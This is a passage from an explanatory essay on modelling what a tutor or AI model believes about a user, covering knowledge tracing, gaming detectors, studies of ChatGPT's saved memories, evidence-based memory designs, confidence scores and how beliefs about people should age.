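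DKT outperformed BKT on every dataset in its first tests. According to Khajah's *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery*, later studies traced most of that advantage to evaluating the two models with different measures. *StanBKT* notes that the gap also narrows on several datasets when BKT allows for forgetting. Khajah's extensions of BKT, which add factors such as problem difficulty and several kinds of student ability, came within 0.04 AUC of the best models on seven of eight datasets. On those seven, given 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the best model would rank at most about four more pairs correctly.

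*UNVaMP* (Cook, Zerouali and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of one neural model to measure how much accuracy is lost by making it interpretable. One version could represent the student in any way that helped prediction, while the other had to predict through a proficiency score for each skill. The unrestricted version was the most accurate of all the models compared on three of four datasets, and the restricted version was only slightly less accurate. The paper also cites a recent comparison in which logistic regression, the family that includes PFA, beat several popular deep models on four benchmarks. Neural networks therefore often predict best, but not always, and not by a large margin.

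DKT doesn't produce a statement about the student that a person could examine. If it predicts an 80% chance of success on a fractions question, it gives no separate number to distinguish knowledge from an easy question or a lucky guess. Khajah points out that it is unclear how earlier practice, the skill and the network's internal state each contribute to the prediction. Cook and colleagues note that deep models can also produce estimates that jump around in ways that are hard to explain. A tutor could still use predicted success, which developers can check, to decide when practice should end, but it couldn't explain to a teacher what the student had failed to learn.

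Giving a parameter a meaningful name doesn't ensure that it measures what it is named for. In *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026) built a model in which practice raises mastery and time lowers it, with a separate forgetting rate for each topic. When they fitted it to real logs, the forgetting rates correlated at 0.83 with topic difficulty. Researchers in this field would normally report this as evidence that the model had measured forgetting.

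They then shuffled the order of the answers, which destroys any information about forgetting, and the correlation remained. They also simulated students who forgot every topic at the same rate but followed the real practice schedule, and most of the correlation returned. In their equations, a higher forgetting rate lowers the expected success rate even during steady practice, so the fitting software had assigned higher forgetting rates to harder topics. When the simulated schedules included rest periods and separate practice on each topic, the method recovered the true rates exactly. Whether the model measured forgetting therefore depended on how the data had been collected, and more data of the same kind would not have fixed the problem.

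### Deciding what an answer means

All of these models start from a record of right and wrong answers, and someone has to decide what goes into it. The change in MATHia's hint rule between 2005 and 2021 shows how much this decision matters. The old rule counted a hint request as an error. With the parameters of the worked example, if a student with an estimate of 0.5 asks for one hint and then answers correctly, the old rule lowers the estimate to 0.20 and the new rule raises it to 0.84.

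Developers can refit the parameters after such a change, but they can't use prediction scores to decide which rule is better, because the model no longer predicts the same outcome. It used to predict whether a student would answer without help, and now it predicts whether the student will answer with at most some help. To compare the rules fairly, developers need an outcome that doesn't depend on either rule, such as a later test without hints.

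Students who game the system make the record even harder to interpret. A student who types numbers until one works will usually fail on the first attempt, which is the only one BKT counts. The tutor will treat that failure as a sign of ignorance, even if the student knew the method but didn't make the effort to use it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, added simulated gaming to two sets of mathematics logs. They altered 5%, 25% or 50% of the training data, fitted BKT, DKT and a logistic regression model, and tested each on unaltered data. Random errors, made by changing right answers to wrong ones, reduced AUC by an average of 15.2%. Those changes are harsher than real guessing, which sometimes succeeds. Simulated hint abuse, which they could add to only one dataset, reduced AUC by 1.8%, and systematic trial and error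 left it almost unchanged.

That last result doesn't show that BKT's estimates of mastery are accurate. The researchers suggest that BKT can treat trial and error as ordinary guesses and slips. Its predictions would then stay accurate, but its parameters would describe something other than learning. The researchers measured only AUC and left the effect on mastery estimates for later work.

### A validated detector that measured the wrong thing

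If gaming distorts the record, a tutoring system can try to detect it and treat those answers differently, but the detector's output is also a belief about the student and can be wrong even when people agree with it. Huang, Dang and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* (2022), studied a detector that used 13 patterns, such as entering three similar wrong answers in a row. Experts had based the patterns on how human coders recognised gaming. Earlier studies had found that the detector matched human judgments in several learning systems, but none had checked whether students learned less the more often it flagged them.

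In 2019, Huang and colleagues applied the detector to 129 students using an algebra tutor. It flagged 18% of their actions, compared with 3.5% and 6.8% in earlier studies of other mathematics tutors. The share of flagged actions correlated at only −0.02 with learning, which they measured as the gain from pretest to posttest divided by the largest gain possible. In one version of the tutor, students whom the detector flagged more often tended to score higher on the posttest.

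The detector flagged far more actions as gaming when students chose answers from menus than when they filled in tables or typed expressions. In that version of the tutor, most menu exercises came in later units, which stronger students reached sooner. These students appeared to game more because they did more menu exercises.

The researchers therefore estimated how much more often the detector flagged each student than would be expected, given the exercise format, the student's pretest score and the amount of practice so far. They developed this correction on the 2019 data and then tried it on two new groups. If gaming is harmful, its correlation with learning should be negative:

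| Year | Students | Original detector | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 129 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| 2020 | 222 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| 2021 | 99 | −0.29 | −0.36 |

The correction also changed a conclusion about teaching. According to the original detector, a redesigned version of the tutor had increased gaming in 2019, although students learned more with it. After the correction, gaming did not differ significantly between the two versions.

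Even the corrected correlations are weak, and correlation with poor learning is an imperfect test of whether a behaviour is gaming. Some students go straight to the final hint and study it as a worked example, so they can learn from the same actions that other students use as a shortcut.

### When a useful memory entry is wrong

OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's answers follow preferences better with its newest memory, but this doesn't establish that the memory's entries describe users correctly. Suppose the entry about quiet dinners leads to restaurant suggestions that the traveller likes. The traveller may prefer quiet places, or may have been taking clients to dinner on every trip. Both explanations predict that the traveller will want a quiet table on the next business trip, so a successful suggestion there doesn't distinguish them. The difference matters once the assistant uses the entry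 to plan a family holiday, and the traveller's choices on that holiday would be much better evidence of which explanation is right.

Developers could also apply the idea behind Kostanian and Beklaryan's shuffled data by answering the same restaurant requests with the user's own entry, with no memory, and with an entry from another simulated user. If "prefers quiet dinners" improves the suggestions just as much for people chosen at random, the entry is working as general advice about restaurants, and the improvement is not evidence that this traveller prefers quiet dinners.

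The menu exercises probably have a counterpart here too. An assistant might infer from several very short messages that a user is impatient, and people reading the same chats might well agree. But people write shorter messages on a phone, so the assistant may mostly be identifying phone users. Comparing each user with others on the same kind of device would correct for this, much as Huang and colleagues corrected for exercise format.

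## What should an assistant write down about its user, and in what form?

Around 1990, researchers working on tutoring systems described inferring a student's beliefs as diagnosis. *Student Modelling* (VanLehn, 1987) explained the term by comparing a tutor who infers beliefs from a student's answers to a doctor who infers an illness from symptoms. In a paper from around 1990, *Bypassing the Intractable Problem of Student Modelling*, John Self argued that no system could produce a complete and correct model of a student, but that a tutor could still teach well with a partial one.

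*Preliminary Evaluation of a Negotiable Student Model in a Constraint-Based ITS* (Thomson and Mitrovic, 2010) summarises Self's advice to designers of student models. They should care more about whether a model is useful than whether it is complete, and they should avoid guessing by getting the student to supply the information. They shouldn't diagnose what the system can't treat, and they should empathise with the student.

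The advice about treatment is harder to apply to an assistant than to a tutor. A tutor has few treatments, and if it responds to every subtraction error with the same worked example, it gains nothing by telling the errors apart. A language model can adjust its answer to almost any sentence in its memory, so asking whether the system can act on an entry rules out very little. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, gives the example of an entry recording that a user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. An assistant could respond by encouraging the user, softening its criticism or suggesting safer jobs, and any of these might be wrong. A stricter test is whether someone can name a request for which the entry should change the answer, and say how. "The user is vegetarian" passes easily, because it should change any recipe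 the user asks for.

An assistant can often learn more reliably about a user's preferences by asking than by guessing. Travellers, for example, know better than anyone whether they like quiet restaurants. In one of the cases that Dash and colleagues examined, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. That is probably true, but the user may have been making a playlist for someone else, and one short question would have settled it. Asking is less reliable when the entry concerns a skill, such as how much statistics the user understands. Thomson and Mitrovic point out that students often over- or underestimate what they know, so a tutor can't rely on their word alone.

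Empathy affects how a note is worded. The student who multiplied ½ by ⅕ and got 1 had used a procedure that is correct for addition, and a tutor can record that instead of a failure at fractions. An assistant can likewise store "asked twice for shorter answers" instead of "is impatient". A note about what the user did is easier for the user to accept and closer to the evidence.

### Keeping the evidence and computing the belief later

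In Judy Kay's accretion representation, the software stores evidence about a user and works out a belief only when a program needs one. Kay (2001) writes in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* that the purpose is to let the software explain what it believes about the user and why. Her example is Jane, who reads a personalised electronic newspaper and wonders why it has picked a story about a Flipper film. Jane may have rated several such films highly and ordered others from an online service that reports to the user model. If the model has kept those records, the newspaper can show them to her. Kay adds that a 1995 European directive already required companies to give people their data in an intelligible form, along with any available information about its source.

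Personis is a software framework that Kay's group built on this idea. It organises a user model as a tree. The branches are contexts, and each leaf is a component, meaning one attribute of the user, such as a preference or a location. Programs use two operations, called tell and ask:

1. A program that has learned something about the user tells the model.
2. The framework adds the time, the program's registered name and the type of evidence, such as an explicit statement. It then appends the item to the component's list.
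3. When a program needs to know something, it asks for the component's value. A filter selects the evidence that this program may see.
4. A function called a resolver interprets that evidence and returns a value. The program can choose a resolver from those it is allowed to use, or accept the default.

A new item never overwrites an old one, so different programs, called resolvers, can draw different conclusions from the same list. One might report a user's location as room 123 and another as "at work". A resolver can also ignore everything that arrived after a given date, so the framework can work out where it would have placed the user on, for example, 1 May 2001.

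BKT, by contrast, combines each answer with the current estimate L and then needs only the new L. A tutor that had kept only L could not have recalculated its estimates when MATHia's designers changed the rule for hints, because that would have required the original record of attempts.

### A statement and four bookings

Suppose that a user tells an assistant in February that they prefer quiet restaurants, and then books four places through a connected app. The component for restaurant noise would hold this list:

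| Date | Source | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Chat | Statement | "I prefer quiet restaurants" |
| 14 March | Booking app | Observation | Booked a lively bar |
| 2 April | Booking app | Observation | Booked a lively bistro |
| 20 April | Booking app | Observation | Booked a quiet restaurant |
| 9 May | Booking app | Observation | Booked a lively grill |

The first resolver returns the user's latest statement, so its answer is that the user prefers quiet restaurants.

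The second resolver considers only the bookings. With the invented rates from the earlier restaurant example, a quiet booking multiplies the odds that the user prefers quiet places by 1.6. A lively booking multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, because people who prefer quiet places choose a lively one 20% of the time and people with no preference do so half the time. Starting from even odds, the four bookings give:

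0.4 × 0.4 × 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.10

Those odds correspond to a probability of about 9%, so this resolver's answer is that the user probably has no preference for quiet.

Each resolver suits a different question. The statement is good evidence of what the user would like, but the bookings may be a better guide to what the user will book next. A third resolver could combine them. If people who prefer quiet places are nine times as likely to make such a statement as people who don't, the statement multiplies the odds by 9, which brings them to 0.92 and the probability to 48%. The evidence in May would then be about evenly balanced.

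In June the user mentions that their visiting brother chose the three lively places. The assistant can now set the resolvers to ignore those bookings. The remaining statement and the quiet booking give odds of 9 × 1.6 = 14.4, or a probability of 94%.

An assistant that stored only a sentence would have had to settle the conflict in May. It might have kept "prefers quiet restaurants", replaced it with "likes lively restaurants", or merged the two into "enjoys both". If it had replaced or merged them, the explanation in June would not have helped much, because the memory would no longer show which bookings had led to the change.

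Sentences do have an advantage over lists of evidence. A language model can write "prefers quiet restaurants except when their brother is visiting" without anyone having created a component for brothers. A model built from components can hold only what someone has defined, and its users may not understand the definitions. Kay's *Learner Control* gives the example of a learner who can't correct the entry "minuend" in their mathematics model without knowing what the word means. A full record of evidence also takes more space than a conclusion and may reveal more. For example, four dated restaurant bookings reveal more about someone's life than "prefers quiet restaurants" does.

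An assistant could store a sentence about its user with links to the messages and events it was based on. The assistant could retrieve the sentence quickly, and go back to the evidence when something contradicted the sentence.

### What ChatGPT stored for 80 people

Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT had written down about its users. They used Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to recruit people who had requested their ChatGPT records under European data-protection law and donated them. Each of the 80 participants had held at least 100 conversations. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries in 1,058 conversations by looking for the points where ChatGPT had used its memory tool. All the entries came from 65 participants, an average of about 32 each.

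The paper reports four main figures, and the researchers measured each in a different way:

| Finding | How they measured it | Comparison with human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT began 96% of entries | Searched the user's message for phrases such as "remember" or "save", and found them for only 84 entries | None reported |
| 28% contain personal data | GPT-4o applied definitions from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | On 100 entries, two authors agreed 88% of the time, and agreed with GPT-4o 74% of the time |
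| 52% have psychological content | GPT-4o sorted entries into seven kinds of mental state | Authors agreed 96% of the time, and agreed with GPT-4o 93% of the time |
| 84% are grounded in what the user said | Compared the words in each entry with the user's history | A separate GPT-4o rating, which authors checked on 50 entries, gave 77% |

The first figure is surprising because OpenAI says the saved list relies on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. Such instructions were rare in these records. The search could have missed requests in unexpected wording or in other languages, and most participants lived in Europe. But the search would have had to miss a great many requests to change the conclusion that ChatGPT usually decided what to save.

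The 28% figure depends heavily on how GPT-4o interpreted the GDPR, which defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. That definition could cover almost every entry in someone's account. GPT-4o evidently applied a narrower standard, and the most common kinds of personal data it identified were names and details of economic, social or cultural identity. Only 7% of entries contained data in the special categories that the law protects more strictly, such as health and religion, but 54% of participants had at least one such entry. OpenAI's documentation said that ChatGPT would not save sensitive information without being asked.

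"Psychological content" is also a broad category. Desires accounted for 73% of the psychological entries ChatGPT recorded, and they include ordinary preferences, so an entry about quiet dinners would count. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries.

The 84% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. It is based on the fraction of an entry's words that also occur in the user's history, although the paper presents it as the share of memories grounded in what the user said. "User likes Nirvana" would score well because the user did type "Nirvana". The history also included entries that ChatGPT wrote earlier, so a new entry could score well by repeating an old one. When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that triggered it, the figure was 47%.

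GPT-4o's ratings are more informative because they concern meaning. Given the full history, GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77% of entries directly or in other words. It rated 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some entries probably deserved higher ratings, since ChatGPT had sometimes drawn on uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. Most entries reflected what people had said, but at these rates a user with 32 entries would have about three with weak or no support.

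All these data predate the system that OpenAI introduced in June 2026. The new system may be more accurate, or it may infer more, but we can't tell which from the 2,050 entries.

### States and traits

An accurate record of what a user said can still mislead if the assistant treats a passing state, such as being upset today, as a lasting trait, such as being an anxious person. Dash and colleagues describe states and traits as the ends of a continuum, with what psychologists call characteristic adaptations between them. These include a person's goals and plans, which last longer than a mood but can change when the person's circumstances do.

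The researchers found that desires and intentions made up nearly 90% of the psychological entries, while emotions and perceptions made up about 20%. An entry could belong to more than one category. They took this as a sign that ChatGPT favours lasting information, as OpenAI says it should. But the category doesn't determine how long an entry stays true, because a desire can last ten years, like wanting to change careers, or ten minutes, like wanting a cheap flight.

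Several entries quoted in the paper have this problem. One records that a user didn't know what a Gantt chart was and then learned that it is a project management tool, so the user already knew this when ChatGPT saved the entry. In another, ChatGPT wrote that a user "is exploring" an idea of Schopenhauer's because the user had asked about one quotation. The entry doesn't show whether the user was studying philosophy or had just happened to see the quotation somewhere.

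Recording a temporary state as a trait matters more when the entry concerns someone's character or health, because it can turn a symptom into a stored diagnosis. Suppose a user writes on Monday that a deadline is overwhelming them. The entry "Felt overwhelmed by a deadline on Monday" describes a state and will remain true of that day. One message can't support the entry "Gets overwhelmed easily", which describes a trait.

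To infer a trait, an assistant needs evidence from separate occasions, preferably in different circumstances. Ten anxious messages in one evening count as one occasion. Staying calm through the next four deadlines should count as evidence that the user is not generally anxious, even though calm users rarely mention being calm. An assistant can make these distinctions only if it records when each piece of evidence arrived and what was happening at the time.

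### Sentences with a confidence score

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps this kind of record in ordinary language. The system, called a general user model (GUM), can take in anything a language model can read, including screenshots and email, and uses it to write propositions about the user. Each proposition has a confidence score, a decay score for how quickly it will become outdated, links to the supporting observations, and a written explanation of the reasoning.

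In one example, the software detects an invitation to a friend's wedding. It gives "User is invited to friend's wedding" a confidence of 1.0, because the invitation is on the screen, but gives "User needs to buy or rent a suit for the wedding" only 0.4, because nobody has said so. ChatGPT's sentences about Nirvana and about being vegetarian have no such scores to distinguish them.

When a new proposition arrives, the system searches for related ones, and a language model rewrites them together. GUM keeps its evidence, as Kay recommended, but it works out beliefs when it writes them rather than when a program queries them. An example in the paper shows the risk. The system has an old proposition that the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing, and a new one that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Each has a confidence of 6 out of 10. The system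 combines them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. This is a stronger claim than either original, since it turns two kinds of episode into a habit and adds that the recipes are a distraction. It should probably have received a lower score than a plain report of the episodes.

The researchers tested GUM on 18 people, who each supplied their latest 200 emails and judged whether each proposition in a sample was true. Participants accepted 76% of the full system's propositions, compared with 73% and 74% for two simpler versions, so the full design didn't make the propositions noticeably more accurate. It did improve the confidence scores. The researchers measured these with the Brier score, for which lower is better. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. The full system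 scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version that couldn't search its older propositions.

GUM's Brier score of 0.17 is less impressive than the paper's description of the system as well calibrated suggests. If 76% of propositions are true, giving every one a confidence of 0.76 would produce a score of 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.18. In a second study, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. They accepted 79% of the propositions, and the Brier score was 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every proposition a confidence of 0.5.

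Most of the error came from scores that were too low, and in the email study, every proposition with the maximum score was correct. The scores therefore help identify which propositions to trust, but a program shouldn't treat a score of 0.6 as a 60% chance of being correct. Developers could correct the scale by comparing past scores with users' judgments.

Participants may have marked some propositions as correct because they would fit most people. One participant accepted a proposition that said they valued their privacy and were interested in how companies used their information. Another compared the propositions favourably with zodiac signs, which people also tend to find accurate. Showing participants some propositions written about other people would reveal how much of the 76% was specific to them.

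In one error, GUM inferred an interest from a phishing email and gave the inference fairly high confidence, although the participant had only received the email and had no such interest. A record of the source would need to show whether the user wrote the text or someone else sent it to them, because the label "email" covers both.

Participants also disagreed about which propositions they wanted to exist at all. One said that a proposition about stress made them feel validated, while another felt judged by the system. A third would have hidden propositions about ability "even if they were true".

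### Profiles built for a purpose

*LOOM* (Cui, Pu and Grossman, 2025) describes a narrower approach, in which a system reads a person's everyday conversations with a language model and offers short courses based on them. The system first reduces each conversation to one statement of what the person was trying to learn, such as "How to cluster customers", with a general theme and an estimated difficulty. It then proposes a course of three or four modules, each with a short quiz.

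LOOM's learner model is a two-level graph, with broad goals such as machine learning on the upper level and the courses that belong to them on the lower. LOOM can suggest a course based on a chat, but it records progress only when learners finish modules or report that they already know the material. A question about clustering therefore counts as evidence of interest, not of knowledge. The graph is also consistent with Self's advice about treatment, because everything in it relates to a course that LOOM can offer.

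Finishing a module is still weak evidence of mastery, as shown by the Lisp students who reached 0.95 but then did worse than expected on the test. Ten colleagues and contacts of the researchers tried LOOM for two days. Most found the courses useful and related to their recent chats, but opinions were mixed on whether the content was correct. The study didn't measure whether participants learned anything.

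*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) offers a way to test a written profile. One language model, the encoder, reads a student's answers and writes a summary of what the student knows. A second model, the decoder, is given only that summary and a new question, and predicts whether the student will answer correctly. If the summary leaves out something important, the predictions should be less accurate.

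The researchers compared this with letting a model predict directly from the student's answers. They used simulated students, whose knowledge they had specified in advance, and real students from Eedi, a mathematics platform. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for three models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken:

| Model | Simulated, from answers | Simulated, from summary | Real, from answers | Real, from summary |
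|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 63 | 79 | 58 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 80 | 66 | 66 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 87 | 71 | 68 |

The summaries reduced accuracy only slightly, and the smallest of these models was more accurate with them. But the results for real students are modest. Students in that dataset answered 68% of questions correctly on average, so always predicting a correct answer would probably be about as accurate as GPT-5 with a summary. Training the decoder improved the predictions, and the resulting system had a higher AUC on the Eedi data than all 14 conventional models in the comparison.

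Writing a description of a student was harder than using one. GPT-4o predicted 98% of simulated students' answers correctly when it was given a perfect description of each student, but only 80% when it had to write the description itself. Predictions were also better when a strong model wrote the description and a weak model used it than the other way round.

A written summary can describe mistakes that a score can't. One simulated student had mastered addition, subtraction and multiplication but forgot to carry, failed on negative numbers and got any question involving a 6 wrong. A conventional model gave the student 0.59 for addition, 0.53 for subtraction and 0.76 for multiplication, with no indication of why. The written summary mentioned negative results and trouble multiplying by 6 or 7, but it was wrong about the 7, missed the carrying and called subtraction a weakness, although the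 student's problem was with negative numbers.

Berthon and van der Schaar also trained an encoder by rewarding it when its summaries led to correct predictions. The summaries became better at stating which skills a student had mastered, but not significantly better at identifying misconceptions or at leaving out ones the student didn't have. As with BKT's parameters, better prediction didn't guarantee a more accurate account of the student in every respect.

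An assistant's developers could run a similar test. They would give a model only the assistant's memory of a consenting user and ask it to predict which suggestions that user will accept or correct next week. They could then repeat the test with the user's full history and with no memory at all. If the model predicted much better from the full history than from the memory, the memory would have left out something useful. Developers would have little reason to keep an entry if removing it never changed a prediction or an answer. The test would need adapting, because Berthon and van der Schaar assume that a student's knowledge stays constant during a short session, while an assistant's user may change over months.

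### Six fields for a memory entry

These designs suggest that an entry should carry a claim, its source, its date, a confidence, a scope and an expiry. For the restaurant example, the entry in late June might be:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Prefers quiet restaurants |
| Source | User's statement in a chat; one booking; user's explanation of three other bookings |
| Date | Stated 3 February; last supported in June |
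| Confidence | High: the user said so, and a choice agrees |
| Scope | Restaurants that the user chooses for themselves |
| Expiry | Check after a year, or sooner if new choices conflict |

The software can fill in the source and date without relying on a language model's judgment. These two fields would prevent several of the errors above. An assistant would have reason to doubt a claim if the source field showed that it came from someone else's email, and it wouldn't mistake ten messages for a pattern if the dates showed that they were all from the same evening.

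Confidence is harder to record, and until developers have checked a model's confidence figures against outcomes, describing the evidence is safer than giving a figure such as 0.7. Software could derive labels such as "stated by the user", "chosen on several occasions" and "inferred from one request" largely from the source field, and a user could see at once whether they were correct.

The scope limits where the assistant applies the claim, so the user's taste for quiet would not affect a colleague's itinerary or the plans for the brother's next visit. The expiry depends on whether the claim describes a state, a plan or a trait. A claim that the user feels overwhelmed by a deadline might expire within days, and a claim that they are preparing for an interview might expire on the day of the interview. A food allergy might need only an occasional check. Calculating these periods is a separate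 problem.

Filling in six fields for every remark would be excessive, but trying to fill them in is a useful test of whether to save the remark. The entry about fear of failure has a claim and presumably a source, but it is much harder to say which future requests it should affect or when it will stop being true. If the assistant can't answer those questions, it doesn't need the entry yet and should instead ask the user when a career decision comes up.

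## How should beliefs about a person age, and what happens when the model itself grows old?

An expiry date works for a belief that will stop being true on a known day, such as the belief that a user is preparing for an interview. Most beliefs about people become unreliable gradually, and nobody knows in advance when they will stop being true.

A stored belief about a person can become wrong because the person changes, as when a student forgets how to factor a polynomial or a user moves to another city. It can also become wrong because the same behaviour no longer supports the same inference. For example, if an assistant infers impatience from short messages, that inference becomes less accurate when a new phone app leads people to write shorter messages, even though they are as patient as before.

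An assistant can allow for changes in people by trusting each belief less as it gets older. That won't help if its method of inferring beliefs has become unreliable, because new beliefs will be wrong too. Developers then have to recheck the method.

### Adding forgetting to BKT

Standard BKT assumes that students never forget, so an estimate of 0.98 in June is still 0.98 in September. Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, use a version with a fifth parameter, F, the probability that a student who knows the skill forgets it before the next question. Once Bayes' theorem has given K, the learning step becomes:

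new L = K(1 − F) + (1 − K)T

The first term covers students who knew the skill and kept it, and the second covers students who have just learned it.

BKT predicts better when it includes forgetting. *Knowledge Tracing Over Time* (Lee, Croteau and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, used four school years of ASSISTments data, training models on each year and testing them on each of the other three. The version with forgetting was more accurate in all 12 combinations, with an average AUC of 0.727, compared with 0.709 without forgetting.

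However, this doesn't show that F measures how people forget over time. The formula applies F once per attempt, whether the next attempt comes ten seconds or ten weeks later. F also stops the estimate from getting very close to 1, so a later mistake lowers it more than it would without F. That could improve predictions even for students who haven't forgotten anything.

### A belief with a half-life

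To make a belief age with the calendar, software can apply the same step once a day. On a day with no new evidence, K is simply the current L, and T now stands for learning outside the software. Repeating the step moves L toward a base rate b, which equals T / (T + F), and the remaining gap shrinks by the same proportion every day. The time that the gap takes to halve is the half-life h. After t days without evidence:

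L(t) = b + (L − b) × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose a tutor's belief that a student knows a skill is 0.98, the base rate is 0.30 and the half-life is 60 days. This base rate and half-life correspond to a daily F of about 0.8% and a daily T of about 0.3%. The belief starts 0.68 above the base rate. After 60 days half of that gap remains, so the belief is 0.30 + 0.34 = 0.64. After 180 days an eighth remains, so the belief is 0.30 + 0.085 = 0.385.

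Ageing also changes how much the next answer matters. The table uses the guess and slip rates from the earlier worked example, 0.2 and 0.1, and leaves out the learning step:

| Days without evidence | Belief | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.995 | 0.86 |
| 60 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 180 | 0.385 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 365 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.05 |

A student who fails a question after six months away would still have an estimate of 0.86 if the estimate did not age. With ageing, it falls to 0.07, and the tutor will offer practice.

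The belief moves toward the base rate rather than toward zero because old evidence gradually stops distinguishing this student from others. A low estimate therefore has to rise, since the student may have learned the skill elsewhere. If the tutor's belief was 0.05, it should be 0.175 after 60 days.

The right base rate may be hard to choose. The example uses the share of students who know the skill before practising it, which is probably too low for someone who once knew it well. Similarly, a person who was vegetarian two years ago is more likely than a stranger to be vegetarian now. The best base rate for an old belief is how often it still holds among people for whom it was true long ago.

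Ageing also conflicts with the mastery threshold of 0.95. In this example the belief drops below it after four days, so a tutor that applied the threshold to aged estimates would keep sending students back to skills they had just finished. It would need a lower threshold for review. At 0.5, it would check the skill again after 106 days.

### Different facts need different half-lives

An assistant that used one half-life for everything would forget allergies too soon or remember moods for too long. Developers could estimate separate half-lives by asking a sample of users whether old entries are still true. If an entry was certainly true at the start and a share p of users confirm it after t days, the half-life is:

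h = t / log₂[(1 − b) / (p − b)]

Here are two examples with invented figures:

| Claim | Base rate | Still true when checked | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is looking for a job | 5% | 20%, after 180 days | 68 days |
| Is vegetarian | 5% | 90%, after a year | About 6 years |

Estimating half-lives from chat logs alone would be less reliable. People who are still vegetarian rarely say so, so silence may only mean that food hasn't come up. A fitted rate can also easily measure something other than what it was meant to. Kostanian and Beklaryan's forgetting rates, for example, mostly reflected how difficult each topic was.

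Some facts expire on a known date instead of fading gradually. OpenAI's example is a memory that a user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which stops being true on Sunday. An assistant should store the calendar date, because "next Saturday" refers to a different day each week. After the party, it should rewrite the plan as a fact about the past, which doesn't need a half-life, just as a date of birth doesn't.

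### How well do assistants keep up?

OpenAI tests ChatGPT on prompts whose right answer changes over time. In one example, a user who has returned from Singapore asks what takeaway food is still available tonight. With a stale memory, ChatGPT lists places in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on Sunday morning, but with the 2026 memory it suggests restaurants near the user's home in California.

*ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, from The Decoder, reports that ChatGPT's success rate for keeping memories up to date rose from 52.2% with the 2025 system to 75.1% with the 2026 one. The new system still fails about a quarter of these time-sensitive tests. It scored 82.8% on recalling facts.

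A trip usually has a known end, but many other changes come up only in passing. Cheng and colleagues test how assistants handle such changes, using simulated users whose circumstances change ten times. After each change, the assistant answers the same multiple-choice questions, each of which depends on two facts about the user. In one example, a user wants ideas for a monthly bridge gathering whose guests used to be mostly over 50 but now include young adults. The assistant retrieves the old age range and recommends activities for experienced players, when the right answer is to pair experienced players with younger ones.

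All the models scored above 0.8 when told the user's current circumstances. When they had to rely on the conversation, most eventually scored less than half as well, and some did no better than random guessing in later periods. The models could use up-to-date facts but had trouble keeping track of them.

Cheng and colleagues also report a memory score, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the model's own performance when given the true facts. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.20 with the whole conversation in context, 0.29 when it extracted facts into an external store, and 0.17 when it kept a compressed summary in context. In a harder version, with 20 changes and longer conversations, the whole-conversation score fell to 0.10. Newer models would probably do better, but the size of the drop suggests that each additional change makes the task harder.

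### Changes that nobody announces

Sometimes a user's message makes an old belief about them wrong without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The question doesn't mention cycling, but it should change the assistant's next suggestion for getting to work.

Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such scenarios and placed the two relevant conversations in a long history. In half of them, both conversations concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives. In the other half, a change in one fact affected another, as with the leg and the bicycle. The researchers then asked three kinds of question:

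- **Direct:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **Misleading:** since the user cycles every day, what maintenance plan should they follow?
- **Practical:** how should the user travel to work this week?

The best general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall:

| Question | Same fact | Change in a related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 92% | 69% |
| Misleading | 30% | 14% |
| Practical | 71% | 55% |

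GPT-5.4 scored 15.7% overall. Gemini usually recognised that a belief was outdated when asked directly, but it often accepted the same belief when the question assumed it. People build assumptions into ordinary requests, so developers can't test an assistant's memory just by asking whether a fact is still true.

Some of the benchmark's answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot in relentless dry heat, and the answer scored as correct is that they have moved. But the user could be on holiday in Arizona. A careful assistant might become less confident that the user lives in Portland and ask, rather than conclude that they no longer do.

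The broken leg raises a related problem, because it will heal. If the assistant deletes the entry about cycling, it will lack a useful fact by the summer. It would do better to suspend the entry and give the injury its own half-life of a few weeks or months.

### Old entries beside new ones

An assistant may store a new fact and still use the old one. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system that compares incoming information with existing entries. The entry containing the old fact was among the three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. The rest stayed in memory alongside the new facts.

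*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of leaving an old statement in place. The researchers gave a model four numbered statements and told it that a higher number meant a newer fact. In one condition, the statements were the current answer to a question and three unrelated statements. In the other, the outdated answer replaced one of the unrelated statements.

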